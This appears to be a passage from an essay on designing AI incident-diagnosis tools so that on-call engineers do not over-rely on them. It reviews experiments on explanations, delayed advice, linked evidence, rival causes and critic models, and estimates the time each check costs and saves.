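*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with mazes, because a path through a maze is slow to find but quick to check. In five experiments, 731 online participants had to pick the real exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

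On small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong exits about as often with the path as without it. On the largest mazes, they accepted fewer wrong exits when shown the path. Writing the same path out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

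This is encouraging for incident response, where diagnosis is hard and mistakes are expensive. But a root-cause explanation doesn't prove that the diagnosis is right in the way that a path crossing no walls proves that a maze exit is right. In the study by Riddell and colleagues, most of Llama 3.3's step-by-step answers included a path that existed in the system, yet only about 2% were correct.

The closest follow-up using a language model is a preregistered experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). They gave 308 people hard yes-or-no style questions with a model's answers. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

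| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, so wrong answers could seem more believable than right ones. Participants agreed with right answers more often than with wrong ones only when they were given links. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the protection they gave against wrong answers. Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of cases, and links alone raised the average time spent on a wrong answer from 53 to 83 seconds.

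### Deciding before seeing the advice

A tool can also delay its advice or show it only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice.

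When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People using the three designs that made them pause followed the wrong advice 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time, with no significant difference between the designs. People without AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so pausing removed only part of the harm. Pausing also didn't raise accuracy across all meals (57%, against 56% with immediate advice), probably because people rejected more of the correct advice too. People least liked the designs that best protected them from errors.

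Later experiments with language models had mixed results. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people write customer-support answers from a reference document. Making them read the document or draft an answer first improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from false AI text. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's conflicting one. An engineer could similarly settle on the right cause and then still spend time on the AI's.

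*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental load. Participants thought "what if" questions helped them more, but those questions helped less. Asking both kinds may have been useless or even harmful.

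An incident tool could ask the engineer to type a first guess at the cause before it shows its own. This would counter anchoring on the AI's suggestion, since the engineer would start from their own explanation. Guessing would take seconds for a familiar alert but could take many minutes for an unfamiliar one, where the engineer might also anchor on a poor guess. No one seems to have tested this with on-call engineers.

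### Claims linked to queries

The simplest change to the suggestion itself is to show the query that produced each claim. Meta had the same aim in 2024, when it wrote that responders should be able to reproduce its system's results themselves. This defends well against invented evidence, because an engineer can run the query and find out in about a minute that a log entry doesn't exist.

*Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Huawei that reports exact statistics with its ranked causes. The tool flags any value that appears in more than 1% of error records and is over three times as common there as in successful ones. The true cause was among its top three suggestions in over 90% of 110 runs on 11 past incidents. Operators named the evidence section as a main reason for adopting the tool, though no controlled test shows that the evidence helped them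 catch mistakes.

In one of the tool's own examples, a particular version of the client software appeared in 26.5% of the error records and in none of the successful ones. The tool's report described that version as "responsible for 26.5% of errors". An engineer could rerun the query and get the same percentage, but that wouldn't show that the version caused any of the errors. Perhaps everyone who used that version was connecting to the same broken servers.

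ARGUS, the Kubernetes agent built by Senja and colleagues, also has to cite retrieved evidence for each claim. The six on-call engineers they interviewed trusted its diagnoses but doubted its recommended fixes. Their doubt was justified in one test, where the agent recommended looking for a missing software image in Amazon's registry, although the image came from a different registry. Two raters gave this recommendation full marks before a practising on-call engineer rejected it.

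Four of the six engineers interviewed found the report too dense to read under stress. They asked for a summary of one or two sentences at the top, less repetition between the cause and its explanation, and names that link straight to the relevant graph or component. These changes may make the report easier to verify, but the engineers were reading reports from staged faults, so the study can't show whether they would follow the links during an outage.

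### Rival causes, each with a test that could refute it

Linked evidence supports the cause the model suggested but doesn't help the engineer think of others, which is the hardest part of checking. A tool could help with this by listing two or three possible causes, each with an observation that would rule it out.

Take Claude's claim that a rise in errors comes from a capacity shortage, when the real fault is a lost cache. Both explanations predict overloaded servers, so a graph of server load cannot separate them. These observations can:

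| Observation | Customer demand outgrew the servers | The cache was lost |
|---|---|---|
| New customer requests in the minutes before the first error | Rising | Flat |
| Share of prompt text that servers can reuse from the cache | Steady at first | Drops sharply |
| Prompt text that servers process per customer request | About the same at first | Jumps |

The first row is the best place to start, because flat demand before the first error would refute the claim that customers had outgrown the service. Lost caches can increase the servers' work even when customers send nothing extra. Suppose customers send 1,000 requests a minute, each adding 500 tokens to a conversation of 50,000. With a working cache, the servers process 500,000 prompt tokens a minute. If 2% of the conversations lose their caches, that triples to 1.5 million.

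The timing matters because apps often retry failed requests, which can make demand appear to rise once the errors begin. The engineer should also check that no servers had dropped out, since that would cause a shortage without any new demand. If demand did rise first, it may have pushed older conversations out of a full cache, and then both causes would be real. Even so, two or three queries would take a few minutes, which is less time than adding servers would take.

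Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, built an agent that works roughly this way. It breaks each possible cause into claims, marks each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence, and ranks the causes by support minus contradiction. It can also report that the case is still open. On 66 real data-centre incidents, its final diagnoses scored 57.7 on average, compared with 51.0 for the same agent without these features. The average run took 457 seconds instead of 316.

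In one incident, a surge of connections coincided with heavy load and storage trouble. The simpler agent reported the disks as the cause, which would have given an engineer no hint that they might be a symptom. JustDiag! reported that the most likely cause was an application overwhelmed by the connections, but it also listed two other possible explanations and the check still needed to decide between them.

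The evidence that listing rival causes helps is weaker than that example suggests. On a subset of ten incidents, removing the competition between causes slightly raised the diagnosis score, from 53.6 to 55.8, though ten incidents are too few to prove much. Rival causes may be more useful to the person reading the report than to the agent writing it, but this is a guess, because a language model did the scoring and no engineers took part. The debugging studies offer some support for it. The professionals whom Xia and colleagues studied coped well with a list of mostly wrong leads that they could test quickly, while the developers in the study by Cambronero and colleagues gained nothing from five patches that had all passed the same tests.

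### An AI that gathers evidence and names no cause

Hebert worried that an engineer who receives conclusions starts to see the system only through the tool. A tool that presents only evidence avoids the most direct form of this problem. Palcuie gives Claude the query behind an alert and asks it to be curious, for instance by splitting the errors by region and type and comparing traffic with last week's. The results are ready when he gets to his computer, five or ten minutes after the page. He also has it follow one failed request through every system it touched, which used to mean opening a separate window for each.

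RCACopilot, an earlier research system for diagnosing incidents, already separates collecting evidence from predicting the cause. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) reports that the part that collects evidence has been in production longer. This suggests that companies find the evidence useful by itself, though that part may also just have been easier to build.

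Withholding the cause can lose time, and the earlier model of restoration time gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose that good evidence cuts diagnosis from 60 minutes to 40. Suppose also that if the tool names a cause, checking it takes 10 minutes, the engineer catches 30% of the wrong ones, and each uncaught error wastes an hour. A wrong cause still leaves the 40 minutes of diagnosis to do, so the average time is 10 + (1 − p) × 82 minutes, where p is the chance that the cause is right. Naming the cause saves time only if p is above about 63%.

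The best agents probably meet that standard on routine failures, but they did not meet it on the hard slowdowns in *Cloud-OpsBench*, where the best model solved 29%. So a team might let its agent name causes for the kinds of failure it has diagnosed well before, and supply only evidence for the rest.

The engineers Senja and colleagues interviewed would probably dislike losing the diagnosis. They estimated that ARGUS would save 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system, but only two to five on routine Kubernetes problems. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". Such trust should worry designers of these tools, because a clumsy fix is sometimes the only visible sign that a diagnosis is wrong.

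The choice of evidence also influences engineers. An agent that shows six graphs of the database and none of the storage layer suggests looking at the database. No published experiment seems to compare on-call engineers who receive a cause with others who receive only the evidence, though that would be the most important test of this argument.

### A second model that argues against the first

A second model could act as the sceptic that Hochstein wants in every incident. It could catch anchoring and failure to update on new evidence, two of the faults that Riddell and colleagues linked most closely to wrong answers.

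Liu and Gao's code audits suggest that telling a model to be sceptical is not enough. Their best instruction, to treat a tool's assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain did not replicate on new code. They got better results by using a separate call to check each note against the code, then showing the auditing model which notes had failed. When the notes contained false assurances, this method raised accuracy by 12 points on 300 unseen pairs of functions. With a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

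If this carries over to incidents, the reviewer should receive one claim at a time and have access to the telemetry, because a reviewer that only reads the finished report will mostly judge its writing. Reassuring claims, such as "the database is healthy", need the most checking because the models accepted these too readily.

A critic can also do harm, because a model told to object will usually find an objection, and an engineer may then drop a correct cause over a plausible but irrelevant doubt. The critic should therefore have to cite an observation that contradicts the cause or report that it found none. A critic that uses the same telemetry as the first model will also miss whatever the telemetry omits. For example, one ARGUS user described an incident in which a cleanup policy had deleted an image, and neither model could have seen that policy. Review by a critic would probably add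 a few minutes, but nobody appears to have measured its effect on engineers during an incident.

### Points left for a person to settle

Palcuie's team uses the mildest of these designs after an incident, when Claude drafts the review and leaves to-dos for people wherever the draft is uncertain. This lets people fill in knowledge that nobody wrote down, and it keeps some wrong causes out of the records that later suggestions draw on. Palcuie finds that Claude does much better when it works from reviews that people have vetted.

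The drawback is easy to accept because customers already have their service back. The method depends on Claude detecting its own uncertainty, so a confident mistake gets no to-do. Palcuie says Claude can detect uncertainty to some extent ("Not perfect, but it is there"), and he also complains that its drafts jump to a single root cause when several factors contributed. His team uses the method in real work, but he gives no figures for how many errors it catches.

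Engineers can't wait for every open question to be answered during a live incident, but a tool can still list those questions. ARGUS must write "Unknown" where evidence is missing and list the signals it failed to retrieve. This works when the system refuses a query, but it did not help with the cleanup policy because the agent never looked for one.

### Whether a tired engineer would bother

One objection is that these measures add work while customers are waiting, so an engineer who has just woken up will skip the rival causes and type anything when asked for a first guess. The evidence partly supports this. Participants in Kim's study usually left the links unopened, even without the pressure of being on call at night. One of the engineers who tried ARGUS's reports routinely skipped the opening sections to find the summary.

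Some of the delay is worth accepting. In the model of restoration time, an extra check saves an average of (1 − p) × (increase in the share of errors caught) × (time lost to an uncaught error). If suggestions are right 80% of the time, the check raises the share of errors caught from 30% to 80%, and an uncaught error wastes an hour, the check saves 6 minutes per incident. It is then worthwhile if it takes two minutes but not if it takes ten. With suggestions that are right 89% of the time, the saving falls to about 3 minutes, so compulsory checks become harder to justify as models improve. If an uncaught error wastes three hours, the saving at 80% accuracy rises to 18 minutes. Teams should keep the longer checks for repairs that are slow or hard to undo, and skip them when a quick rollback would test the cause anyway.

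An agent can do most of the checking for the engineer by running a query that could refute its own suggestion and putting the result in the first line, for example "Capacity shortage: unlikely, customer requests were flat before the errors." Such checking added about two minutes in *JustDiag!*, which would fit into the time the engineer spends getting to a computer. Showing the result this way makes a wrong suggestion easier to spot. It won't catch every error, since the agent may choose the wrong query or misread the result, but it doesn't rely on a tired person to check carefully.

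The objection is strongest against making people decide before they see the AI's answer, because no agent can do that for them. If a team has two responders, an easier option is for one of them to start investigating without reading the AI's message. Grafana Labs' engineers did this by accident, so a wrong answer from their AI would not have misled them.
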